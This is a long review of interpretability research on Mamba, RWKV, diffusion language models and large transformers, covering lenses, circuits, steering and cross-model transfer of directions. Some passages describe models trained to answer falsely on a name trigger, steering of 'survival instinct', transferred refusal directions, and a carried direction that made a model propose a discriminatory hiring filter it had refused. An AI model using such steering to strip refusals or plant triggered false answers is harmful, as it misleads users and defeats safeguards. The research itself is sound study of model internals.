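Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first direct test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* To test steering, they compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, and gave both the same chat training. They used pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one ending with the answer that shows a behaviour, such as survival instinct, and the other with the opposite answer. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations at the two kinds of answer. Steering changed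 the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, but these maxima come from different behaviours (survival instinct and hallucination), so they allow only a rough comparison of the models. Neither model responded much on sycophancy. In a larger pair, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more steadily, whereas Llama 2's response did not always increase with steering strength.

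Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because everything they remember passes through a small state, so they also tried adding a vector to the state itself. In one example, they subtracted the state produced by "Write in English" from the state produced by "Use French", and added half the difference once, just before RWKV replied with a story about dogs. RWKV wrote the story in French. On the multiple-choice behaviours, steering both the state and the residual stream worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. One likely reason is that changing the residual stream already alters the state.

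To test probing, the team trained Mamba and the transformer BTLM to give systematically wrong answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and right answers when "Alice" did. They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, using only questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. An AUROC of 1 means the probe's output matches the correct answers, and 0 means it matches Bob's. Logistic regression averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM.

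Individual scores varied widely around the averages. On Mamba, the same probe scored 0.97 for the sentiment of a text but 0.50 for squaring numbers. Unsupervised probing, which looks for a truth-like direction without labels, was less reliable. One such method scored only 0.54 on both models when its training data mixed the two characters, so testing it on the transformer alone would have revealed the weakness.

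### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Both lenses depend on the fact that each layer only adds to the residual stream. If h_ℓ is the stream as it enters layer ℓ, the model's output is

logits = Norm(h_ℓ + everything that later layers add) · W_U

where Norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the matrix that turns an activation into a score for each token. The logit lens leaves out the later layers:

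LogitLens(h_ℓ) = Norm(h_ℓ) · W_U

The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that point. But a middle layer may encode its prediction differently from the last layer. The tuned lens allows for this by learning a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer, which it trains to match the model's final prediction:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Paulo and colleagues fitted tuned lenses to three sizes of Mamba and to an RWKV model. As in transformers, the predictions improved with depth, and the tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer.

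The logit lens did badly in Mamba's early layers because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into activations and activations into tokens. If the embedding of "gave" is (1, 0) and that of "a" is (0, 1), an early layer might hold (1, 0.1) after "John gave", which is still mostly the embedding of "gave". Multiplying this by the embeddings gives "gave" a score of 1 and "a" a score of 0.1, so the lens appears to predict "gave" again. A model with a separate output matrix can learn to map the embedding of "gave" to a high score for "a", so its early layers look more sensible.

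Transformers can also share the matrix, as GPT-2 does, so this problem has little to do with recurrence. The tuned lens only reduces the problem. It still returned the input tokens at the earliest layers of a small Mamba model, and at every size its predictions for Mamba were worse than those for Pythia or RWKV at the same relative depth.

### Indirect object identification without heads

Paulo and colleagues did not study circuits. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the circuit that performs this task in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. They used prompts with three names because versions with two names were so easy that the results were misleading. In one prompt, three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to an office, and the model has to complete "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to"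 with "Lucas". The model got about 96% of such prompts right.

Methods that operate on whole layers carried over to Mamba almost unchanged because Mamba, like a transformer, has a residual stream. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could remove a layer's output, replace its input, or patch the connection between two layers as they would in a transformer. Removing outputs and replacing inputs both pointed to layers 0 and 39 as important.

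Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had to adapt the search for where information moves between words. In GPT-2 only attention heads move it, so a researcher can patch the heads. A Mamba layer can move it through the convolution or the state-space block, and the block gets its input from the convolution. They therefore blocked both routes by replacing the convolution's input at every position with activations from a prompt that had a different answer. They did this in every layer, then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every final set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, but 82% of the sets lacked layer 0, which evidently matters mostly for processing each word on its own.

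They also changed edge attribution patching to give each connection a separate score at each position, instead of adding up the positions.

Layer 39 performs much of the function that the Name Mover Heads perform in GPT-2. Its convolution shifts each name one position forward, its state-space block carries the names to the end of the sentence, and the layer writes the information that later layers need at the final position. To test this, the researchers averaged the block's input for each name. They then subtracted one name's average from the input and added another's, which changed the model's answer as intended more than 95% of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in a sentence, but much less so between those and the two repeated names. Some earlier layer must therefore mark a name as repeated, but the study does not establish how.

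Mamba's convolution should cover the current token and the three before it, but the weights for the furthest token are always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code. At the last of the five names, the convolution therefore receives no input from the full stop three tokens earlier, which would show that a second sentence has begun. Someone who relied on the published description of the architecture might have concluded that layer 39 performs a step that it cannot perform.

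The evidence for layer 39 is good because several different experiments support it. But the explanation is coarser than the one for GPT-2, where each of the 26 heads has a role. A Mamba layer runs many small states in parallel, and they aren't grouped into units as convenient as heads.

### Similar concepts, hybrids and experts

More methods might carry over between transformers and Mamba if both represent the same concepts. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matched the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Mamba with those of one on Pythia and found near-complete agreement, except for latents related to formatting and document boundaries. It concludes that circuit analysis and steering should transfer with high fidelity. That goes further than the evidence, because two models can represent the same concepts and compute them differently.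 The study may also overstate the agreement, as it acknowledges, because the Pythia dictionary had 32,768 latents and the Mamba one 12,288, which gave each Mamba latent many possible matches.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) notes that interpretability has so far brought few practical improvements to state-space models, while hybrids that combine them with attention have beaten pure transformers on speed and accuracy. There is less direct evidence on hybrids, and Paulo and colleagues left one out because it contained attention. A circuit made only of a hybrid's attention heads would miss any information the recurrent layers carry from one word to the next.

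Mixture-of-experts models, which include many current language models, differ from ordinary transformers mainly in their MLP blocks. Each block is replaced by a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. Barez and colleagues warn that patching one layer can change which experts are used in later layers. Suppose a later router scores expert A at 2.1 and expert B at 2.0, and picks the higher. A patch that lowers A's score by 0.2 makes the router pick B instead, and the output changes by the full difference between the two experts' outputs. The researcher measures a large effect but can't tell how much of it came from the patched information and how much from the switch. Repeating the patch with the original experts fixed would help to separate the two.

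Attribution patching has the opposite problem. A gradient describes very small changes, which would leave A in place, so the estimate omits the switch. Each layer also has from 8 to more than 256 experts, which makes the search for a circuit much larger.

### When the model writes every word at once

A researcher applying an SAE to a diffusion model must choose which positions and steps to use. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs on masked positions and others on visible ones in two models, Dream and LLaDA. To steer, they added a latent's direction at each of 30 steps. At the deepest layer they tested in Dream, steering scored 0.38 on a scale that combines concept strength with fluency. The same procedure scored −0.02 in Qwen2.5, a similar model that writes from left to right. At a middle layer, Qwen scored slightly higher than Dream (0.14 against 0.11). Repeating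 the intervention 30 times may account for some of Dream's advantage at the deepest layer, so the scores do not show that its latents are better.

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes the model's predictions worse, and researchers treat a small decline as a sign of a good SAE. In Dream's early layers, the replacement sometimes improved the predictions. A perfect reconstruction would leave them unchanged, so an improvement means that the SAE has altered the computation, and the most accurate SAE no longer gets the best score.

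Zhou and colleagues found that steering equally at every step wastes effort and damages the text, because different properties settle at different times. In MDLM, half of the change in topic had occurred by 2% of the way through generation, and half of the change in sentiment by 23%. In Dream, all of the change came in the last quarter. Steering mainly while a property was forming gave a better balance of control and quality. Steering also made LLaDA repeat itself, and because repetitive text is easy to predict, the usual measure of fluency gave it misleadingly high scores. Zhou and colleagues therefore relied on a language model's judgement of LLaDA's fluency instead.

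When studying circuits in diffusion models, it is hard to change the meaning of a prompt without also changing the task of filling in blanks. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) kept the blanks and the schedule of steps the same in both runs and changed only the visible words that determine the answer. They compared two diffusion models with the left-to-right models they were built from, keeping the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in each model.

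On indirect object identification, the important connections in Dream and Qwen had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.193. Ablating the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of random unshared connections left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the overlap was 0.008, and the average depth of the important connections moved from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8.

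The adapted method therefore seems to find connections that matter, even where the old mechanism is absent. But the comparison covers only prompts that both models answered correctly, and for Countdown that was about a fifth of the prompts. Dream's important components were also less specialised in names than Qwen's, so someone looking for a clear equivalent of a Name Mover Head might wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

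### DiffusionGemma

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger diffusion model, which Google DeepMind adapted from its Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma fills a "canvas" of 256 tokens, usually in 12 to 16 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector

s = Σ_v p(v) e_v

where p(v) is the probability it gives to token v and e_v is that token's embedding. A person can read the tokens but not the vector. If the vectors are unreadable, the longest chain of computation between readable points is up to 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4. If they are readable, it is only 1.1 times as long.

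Engels and colleagues used the logit lens to reduce each vector to a few tokens. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 0.03 left the model's scores on mathematics, science and coding tests unchanged. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up within ten positions of the vector's own. These vectors are easy to decode with the logit lens because the model builds them from token embeddings. Engels and colleagues caution that the remaining tokens could still carry reasoning that nobody can follow.

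Methods that score a single answer are hard to apply when a model can write an answer before it finishes reasoning and revise it later. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer first, the model favoured 9 at step 4. It then worked through the explanation further down the canvas and had changed the answer to 8 by step 7. A logit difference measured at step 4 would therefore describe a different answer from one measured at step 7. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next terms and only then replaced it, so a digit needed for the calculation was missing from the final text.

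### A wrong assumption or a missing step?

A bad result on a new architecture can mean that the method's assumption is false there, or that the researcher has left out part of the network's calculation. The logit lens gave a bad result for the first reason in Mamba's early layers. Paulo and colleagues applied the formula correctly, but the activations mostly held the current word instead of a guess at the next one.

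In MDLM, the calculation was incomplete. The model's output layer rescales activations by an amount that depends on how much of the text is still blank, and the simple lens skipped this. Zhou and colleagues measured how often each version of the lens agreed with the final text, at the best layer and step:

| Model | Parameters | Simple lens | Lens with the full output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million | 8% | 87% |
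| SEDD | 124 million | 72% | 86% |
| Dream | 7 billion | 93% | – |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 100% | – |

MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training text, and differ only in their training objective. A researcher who had tried the simple lens on the other three models would have had no reason to expect it to fail on MDLM. An easy check is to apply the lens at the last layer, where it should repeat the model's own output calculation. A score of 8% even there shows that a step is missing.

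The corrected figure can also mislead, because it includes words that were already visible, which the model only has to copy. At positions that were still blank, agreement was only 53.1%.

Nobody yet knows which explanation applies to DiffusionGemma. The logit lens worked on the vectors passed between steps, but Engels and colleagues "struggled" to get it working well on the layers inside each step, and they list the reason as an open problem. They suggest trying a tuned lens. If a tuned lens recovered the model's predictions, the information would be present in the middle layers, and the logit lens would be failing because it assumes they use the same encoding as the output. If the tuned lens also failed, the question would remain open, because one matrix per layer may be too simple if the encoding changes from one step to the next.

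## Do methods and findings hold as models grow?

Methods for finding circuits still work on models hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but the resulting explanations may hold only in part. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found 45 components that largely determine how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. Their account of how the key attention heads pick the right letter held when the answers were labelled A to D, but only partly held when the labels were random letters. Within a model family, simple mechanisms often recur across sizes, though usually in different places.

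### What counts as the same mechanism?

Suppose head 3 in layer 5 of a small model copies names. We have no reason to expect the same of head 3 in layer 5 of a larger model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. This is true even of two models with the same architecture and training data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

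- Function: the components do the same job, wherever they are.
- Position: they are at the same depth, either in absolute terms (layer 3) or relative to the whole network (halfway up).
- Development: they appear at the same point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens.
- Relation: they interact with other components in the same way. An induction head, for example, works with another head that attends to the previous token.
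- Configuration: they occupy similar regions of weight space, the space of possible values for the weights.

Trott considers only function strictly necessary for a claim of sameness, but agreement on the other axes makes the claim more convincing. Induction heads do well on four of the five axes. They perform the same function in models of various sizes, develop at similar times, tend to be at similar relative depths and by definition share a relation to another head.

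Trott tried out two of the axes, position and development, on heads that attend to the previous token. The score for a head on a sentence of n tokens is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. If the second, third and fourth tokens of a sentence give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of their attention to the token before, R is 0.8. The study covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine models of each size trained from different random seeds. It measured every head at 16 points in training.

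The highest score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

Position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was only some tendency towards the middle layers. A difference in position between a small model and a large one may not be due to size, since two models of the same size can differ in the same way.

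Trott identified the heads in this study by their attention pattern alone. He did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the results do not show that the heads share a function.

### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested function more directly. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. The four tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing a pronoun to match a name. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

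Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a Name Mover Head after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a head that makes the next item in a sequence more likely, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady during these changes.

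To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps and measured how much of each step the expected heads accounted for:

share = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating every component that could affect the step

For example, the Name Mover Heads should depend on the S-Inhibition Heads. If cutting off the S-Inhibition Heads lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and cutting off everything before the Name Mover Heads lowers it by 2, the S-Inhibition Heads' share of the effect is 60%.

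The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in which heads write the answer. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. This held in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the 70-million-parameter model never learned the task). A tool that monitored only head 4.6 would have stopped detecting name copying after 30 billion tokens, although the model still solved the task in much the same way.

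The circuits did differ in some details. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M did not use Duplicate Token Heads. Heads that make repeated words less likely helped with the task in Pythia, but their counterparts in GPT-2 small pushed the output away from the right answer. Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

This is good evidence that models keep using the same algorithm across a roughly 17-fold increase in size, but Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm in detail only for IOI and only in one family of models trained on the same data. All four tasks were also easy enough for small models to do. A harder task might allow more than one solution, and larger models might learn a different one.

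Circuit quality is hard to compare across model sizes because different measures can give opposite results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits for the copying task kept 29 to 32% of the connections in the smallest Pythia model and only about 3% in one with 1.4 billion parameters. The average KL divergence from the full model rose from about 0.25 to between 0.51 and 0.65, which suggests that the larger model's circuits were worse. But those circuits kept 83 to 94% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 80 to 89% in the smallest model, which suggests that they were slightly better. One possible reason is that the smallest model was often wrong and probably less confident, so its circuits had less confidence to lose.

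### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues chose a task that small models cannot do. When the answer had to be a letter, Chinchilla models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters got 25% and 26% of questions right, where guessing would give 25%. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68%. The smaller models therefore had no circuit for the task that could guide the study of the largest one.

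The model has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in all, which makes exact patching slow. (Faster estimates such as AtP* came later.) The team began with a cheaper method, logit attribution, which converts each component's output directly into logits:

direct effect = W_U · (component's output) / r

Here W_U is the same matrix as in the logit lens, and r is the divisor in the final normalisation. One run gives this value for every component. 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks supplied 80% of the total positive effect on the right letter. The team then replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different answer. The model mostly switched to that question's letter, which confirms that these components jointly influence the answer.

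Patching the 45 components one at a time gave a different order of importance than ranking them by direct effect. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the team had no satisfying explanation for this. Head 24.18 mattered far more than its direct effect suggested, because it passes information about which answer is right to other heads.

Those other heads are the "correct letter" heads. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that they search for the Nth item in a list. They compressed each head's queries and keys to three dimensions, which did no harm on ordinary questions, and then changed the prompts to see whether those dimensions really encoded a place in a list:

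| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers, or no introduction | Little change |
| Random capital letters as labels | Only a third to a half of the effect recovered |
| Numbers as labels | The heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The result for numbers is hard to interpret, because Chinchilla itself did badly on those questions. The result for random letters is more informative, because the choice of letters should not have mattered if the heads encoded only an item's place in the list. The three dimensions seem to combine general information about list position with something specific to A, B, C and D. More tests on ordinary questions would not have revealed this, because those questions always use the same labels.

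### Larger models since 2025

Several later studies have traced mechanisms in models of this size. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B short stories in which two people each fill a container. For example, Bob might fill a bottle with beer and Carla a cup with coffee, and the question would be what Carla believes the cup contains. They proposed that the model labels each person, object and drink as first or second, uses these labels to work out which drink the question is about, and then retrieves the word, a process they call a lookback.

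To test the idea, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They ran the model on both stories and copied the final token's activation from the second run into the first. If the activation already contained the word, the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If it contained only a pointer to the first drink, the answer should change to "beer", the first drink in the original story. Patching at any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea".

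This is strong evidence, because "beer" is not the correct answer to either story and few other explanations would predict it. The test also worked when the team copied the whole residual stream, so it does not depend on the flexible matching that can make an algorithm appear to fit a random network. However, each experiment used 80 stories built from templates, all of which the model had answered correctly. The team also studied Llama 3.1 405B, so such experiments are feasible on much larger models.

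Stories with two characters may make the mechanism look simpler than it is. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025, *Mixing Mechanisms*) studied how models retrieve paired items, such as who loves which food. Earlier research on short lists had found that models look up a pair by its position. In longer lists, this method became unreliable for pairs in the middle. Models then also used the other half of the pair (finding "Ann" through "pie") and a direct pointer to the answer. The mixture was consistent across nine models. An explanation can therefore fail on a larger task even when the model stays the same size.

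The order of a prompt can matter as much as its length. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to find, say, the fruit in a list. They took the query vectors of a small set of heads at the end of this prompt and inserted them into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in another list. The model usually chose the fruit in the new list. The same heads worked for several other kinds of question, but not all:

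| What the model has to find | Share of prompts where the swap worked |
|---|---|
| A type of object | 86% |
| A person with a given profession | 84% |
| A landmark in a given country | 58% |
| A person of a given nationality | 50% |
| A word that rhymes | 4% |

The swap also worked across languages and list formats, but did poorly when the question came before the list. Then the model can check each item while reading it and store the result with the item, so it relies less on the filter heads. Patching one filter head at a time often had little effect because other heads compensated, so Sen Sharma and colleagues had to search for a set of heads to patch at the same time. The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small compensate in a similar way.

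These studies are still exceptions. Most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). It describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 small and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems.

### Is size the right thing to compare?

Larger models also differ from smaller ones in design. In standard attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values, where values are the information that a head passes on. In grouped-query attention, which many newer models use to save memory, several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this difference affects circuits more than size does. The study compared Pythia, which uses standard attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses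 the grouped kind. It removed heads one by one, most important first, until performance had fallen by 80%:

| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to study than people assume. The results show that size alone is a poor guide, but they are weaker evidence that Qwen's circuits are simple. Six or seven of Qwen's heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one set does more damage than removing one head in Pythia. In both Qwen models in the table, the critical heads for IOI and for facts were also in the first layer. Removing them may disrupt processing that every task needs, as Li and Subramani found when they removed MLP blocks. Venkatesh's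 controls don't rule this out because they removed heads from other layers. Qwen and Pythia were also trained on different data, as the paper acknowledges.

Within a model family, the number of layers and their width can have different effects. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) examined how models handle sentences like "What did she buy?", where "what" is the object of "buy". At each size, models used a shared mechanism for different constructions of this kind, but models with more layers carried it out in earlier layers. Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, which have the same number of layers but different widths, gave similar results.

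If mechanisms carry over, a small model's circuit should help predict a larger one's. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns which components of a small model correspond to which components of a larger one, and uses the small model's importance scores to propose a circuit. Across six tasks, this worked best from Llama 3 1B to 3B, and less well for larger gaps in size and for Qwen2.5. Some predicted circuits were more faithful than those found by scoring the larger model's components directly. That doesn't necessarily make them better circuits, since a worse circuit can score higher on faithfulness.

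### Are the parts of larger models easier to understand?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested with people whether larger models have clearer parts. Larger models might, because when a network has more units, there is less need for each one to respond to several things. The study used 767 units from nine image models, the smallest being GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some of the models were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

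In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model's units were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs' units were slightly harder. Images synthesised to activate the unit helped less than photographs did.

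The 80% came from an easy version of the test, in which the two new photographs were the ones in the dataset that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply and were close to chance with synthetic images. People had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme examples but did not understand its general behaviour.

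All nine models are tiny by current standards, so the study cannot rule out a benefit in much larger models. It also treats each unit separately, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used to find concepts spread over many units.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

Before comparing SAEs from models of different sizes, we need to know how much two SAEs trained on the same model agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched the latents in each pair of SAEs one-to-one to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at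 least 0.7.

By this standard, two SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Model size may not explain the difference, because the Llama SAEs also had about four times as many latents. On Pythia-160M, increasing the number of latents reduced the overlap.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still had no match in the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss concepts that another SAE trained on the same model would find.

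The overlap between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. Most of these experiments used TopK SAEs. An older type, which uses a ReLU and a penalty on large activations, had more latents in common across seeds. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs of this type on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Without a baseline of this kind, a comparison between sizes can be misleading. Suppose we match the latents of a small model and a large one by the texts that activate them, and 25% have a partner. If two SAEs both trained on the large model share only 30% by the same measure, 25% is close to the most we could expect, and it doesn't show that the models have little in common. This problem is separate from Heap and colleagues' finding that explanation scores for trained and random networks move closer together as models grow.

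Comparisons can also overstate how well features match across models or layers. Paulo and Belrose point to a study that successfully matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind, which trained the SAEs, told them that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, so the matches may result largely from the shared starting weights. Repeating the comparison with SAEs trained from different seeds would show how many matches remain.

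## Can a direction found in one model be used in another?

Researchers can often use a direction from one model in another, but they have to translate it first, and the translation works well only if fitted on the right kind of text. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred a direction that makes models refuse requests between 100 pairs of models. When they fitted the translation on ordinary questions, the translated direction had 54% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised this to 102%, while a translation fitted only on school mathematics gave 2%.

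### Fitting a map between two models

A direction from a small model might be a list of 2,048 numbers, while a larger model's activations have 8,192. Even when the sizes match, two models may encode the same concept along different directions.

To translate a direction, researchers run the same prompts through both models and save an activation from each, usually at the last token and at a similar relative depth. The prompts need no labels. They then fit a linear map:

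y ≈ xW + b

Here x is the activation in the source model, where the direction comes from, and y is the activation in the target model on the same prompt. Ridge regression fits W and b to predict y from x, with a penalty λ on large entries in W. A direction d in the source becomes dW in the target. b cancels because a direction is a difference between activations. For example, the refusal direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones.

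To measure success, researchers compare the carried direction with the native one, which they build in the target from labelled examples:

R = (carried effect − baseline) / (native effect − baseline)

Recovery (R) is the effect of a direction taken from another model, as a share of the effect of the model's own direction. Suppose a model normally refuses 2% of harmless requests. Adding its own refusal direction raises this to 52%, and adding one from another model raises it to 27%. Recovery is then (27 − 2) / (52 − 2) = 50%.

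The ratio is unreliable when the native direction has little effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal in which the success rate was 71.0% with carried directions, 68.0% with native ones and 65.7% at baseline. The recovery would be 230%, but the advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem for refusal by using only targets whose native direction raised refusals by at least 30 percentage points.

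### Successes that random directions could match

Several groups have successfully transferred directions between models. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) did so for refusal and for removing backdoors, in models with up to 3 billion parameters, using maps trained on each task's own data. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that probes transferred from a small Pythia model to a larger one were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Directions that change the language of a model's answers transferred well between two Gemma models for some languages and poorly for others.

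In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied a direction for unsafe tool calls, which are harmful actions that a model proposes to take with software. They fitted the map on harmless prompts only. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model refused to filter out job applicants who had attended public schools, but it proposed the filter when they applied a direction carried over from the 8-billion-parameter version.

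A large enough change to a model's activations along any direction can disrupt the model, so a change in behaviour doesn't show that a direction taken from another model has kept its meaning. Syed (2026) tested for this in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. He fine-tuned four models from different families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on insecure code, after which the models often put code into answers where it didn't belong. For each model, he computed the direction from its original activations to its fine-tuned ones, then subtracted that direction to suppress the behaviour.

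Native directions removed the unwanted code from between 21 and 51 of 115 responses. Carried directions removed it from between 13 and 46 responses in six of the 12 ordered pairs. As controls, Syed subtracted random directions of the same length, including some at right angles to the real one, and he considered an effect specific only if every control achieved less than half of it. Native directions passed this test in three of the four models and were borderline in Gemma. All six carried directions failed. For example, Qwen's direction reduced the number of affected responses in Llama from 79 to 33, but directions unrelated to insecure code reduced it by roughly as much.

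The same Llama model had hardly reacted to random directions of the same length as its native one. One possible explanation is that the transferred directions were longer and so disrupted the model regardless of where they pointed. The maps were also based on only 115 prompts.

### Eleven models and three tools

Armstrong and colleagues used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains and gave every control the same strength as the native direction. Their 11 chat models come from five families and have 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each can be paired with any of the other ten as its target, which makes 110 ordered pairs. They carried three tools:

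- The refusal direction, which they added to the target's activations on harmless prompts.
- A correctness direction, which is the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions. It picks the answer that lies furthest along it, on science questions (ARC) and TruthfulQA.
- A sentiment probe, built from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

The table shows recovery for the first two tools and raw accuracy for the third. For the third tool, guessing would score 50%, and the native probe scores 89.5%. "Task prompts" are unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool works on.

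| Data used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

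A negative recovery means answers chosen with the tool were worse than those the model chooses without it. The refusal column covers 100 pairs because Mistral-7B refuses only 9% of harmful prompts, which made it an unsuitable target.

Here the controls recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the recovery came from the transferred direction itself, unlike in Syed's experiment. Model size made little difference once the map's data included task prompts. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% of the effect in one with 70 billion, and a direction transferred the other way recovered 96%. Figures slightly above 100% come partly from measuring at a single steering strength. Across all strengths, the average recovery was 95%.

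The result in the table's second row used 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, but 16 of each gave the same average for refusal. With only 16 of each, the choice of prompts sometimes mattered. Of 500 runs, 97% recovered at least 80%, but the worst recovered 44%.

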